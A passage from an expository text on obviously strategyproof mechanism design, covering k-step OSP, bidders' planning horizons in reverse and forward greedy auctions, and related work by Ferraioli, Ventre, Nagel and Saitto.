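over the types v in group A. A mechanism is k-step OSP for some payments exactly when it respects the limit on questions and this graph has no negative cycle.

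If a mechanism respects that limit, the new graph has a negative cycle exactly when the ordinary OSP graph does. The algorithm must therefore still be two-way greedy, and the planning horizon restricts only the number of questions, where consecutive questions to the same agent count as one.

### Whether planning further ahead helps

A longer horizon allows more mechanisms, and the quality of the outcome can improve abruptly. Suppose each bidder for a single item has one of ten possible values, each far above the one before. A reverse greedy auction can always find the highest bidder if bidders plan at least three moves ahead. If they plan only two, no mechanism guarantees any fixed share of the highest value. With d possible values, the threshold is d/2 − 2, rounded up. For every problem in which greedy algorithms come within a factor p of the best total, the same horizon is enough to achieve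 that factor.

Forward greedy auctions require bidders to plan d − 3 moves ahead when there are at least d bidders (seven moves in this example). The difference from reverse auctions comes from how many values one question can cover. In a reverse auction, once bidder 1 has denied that her value is the lowest, the auctioneer can ask bidder 2 about the two lowest values together and reject her at either, because bidder 1 is worth at least as much. Bidder 2 can then move one step ahead, and the auctioneer can ask bidder 1 about two values. In a forward auction, the auctioneer can accept a bidder at the second-highest value only after every other bidder has denied having the highest, so he must ask most bidders about each value separately.

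Values that are close together make the problem easier, because a designer can treat them as a single value. Ferraioli and Ventre suggest that better results may be possible when values cluster around a few centres. They leave open how agents' short planning horizon affects scheduling and other problems with more than two outcomes.

Agents can also be more sophisticated in ways other than planning further ahead. In earlier work, Ferraioli and Ventre let each agent reason case by case about a limited number of other agents, and found that schedules improved little unless that number was very large. Nagel and Saitto's *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* ranks all strategyproof mechanisms by how much of this reasoning an agent needs to recognise her best strategy. The ranking agrees with OSP and strong OSP where those definitions distinguish two mechanisms. It also compares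 mechanisms that satisfy neither, so a designer can give up some simplicity for other goals.
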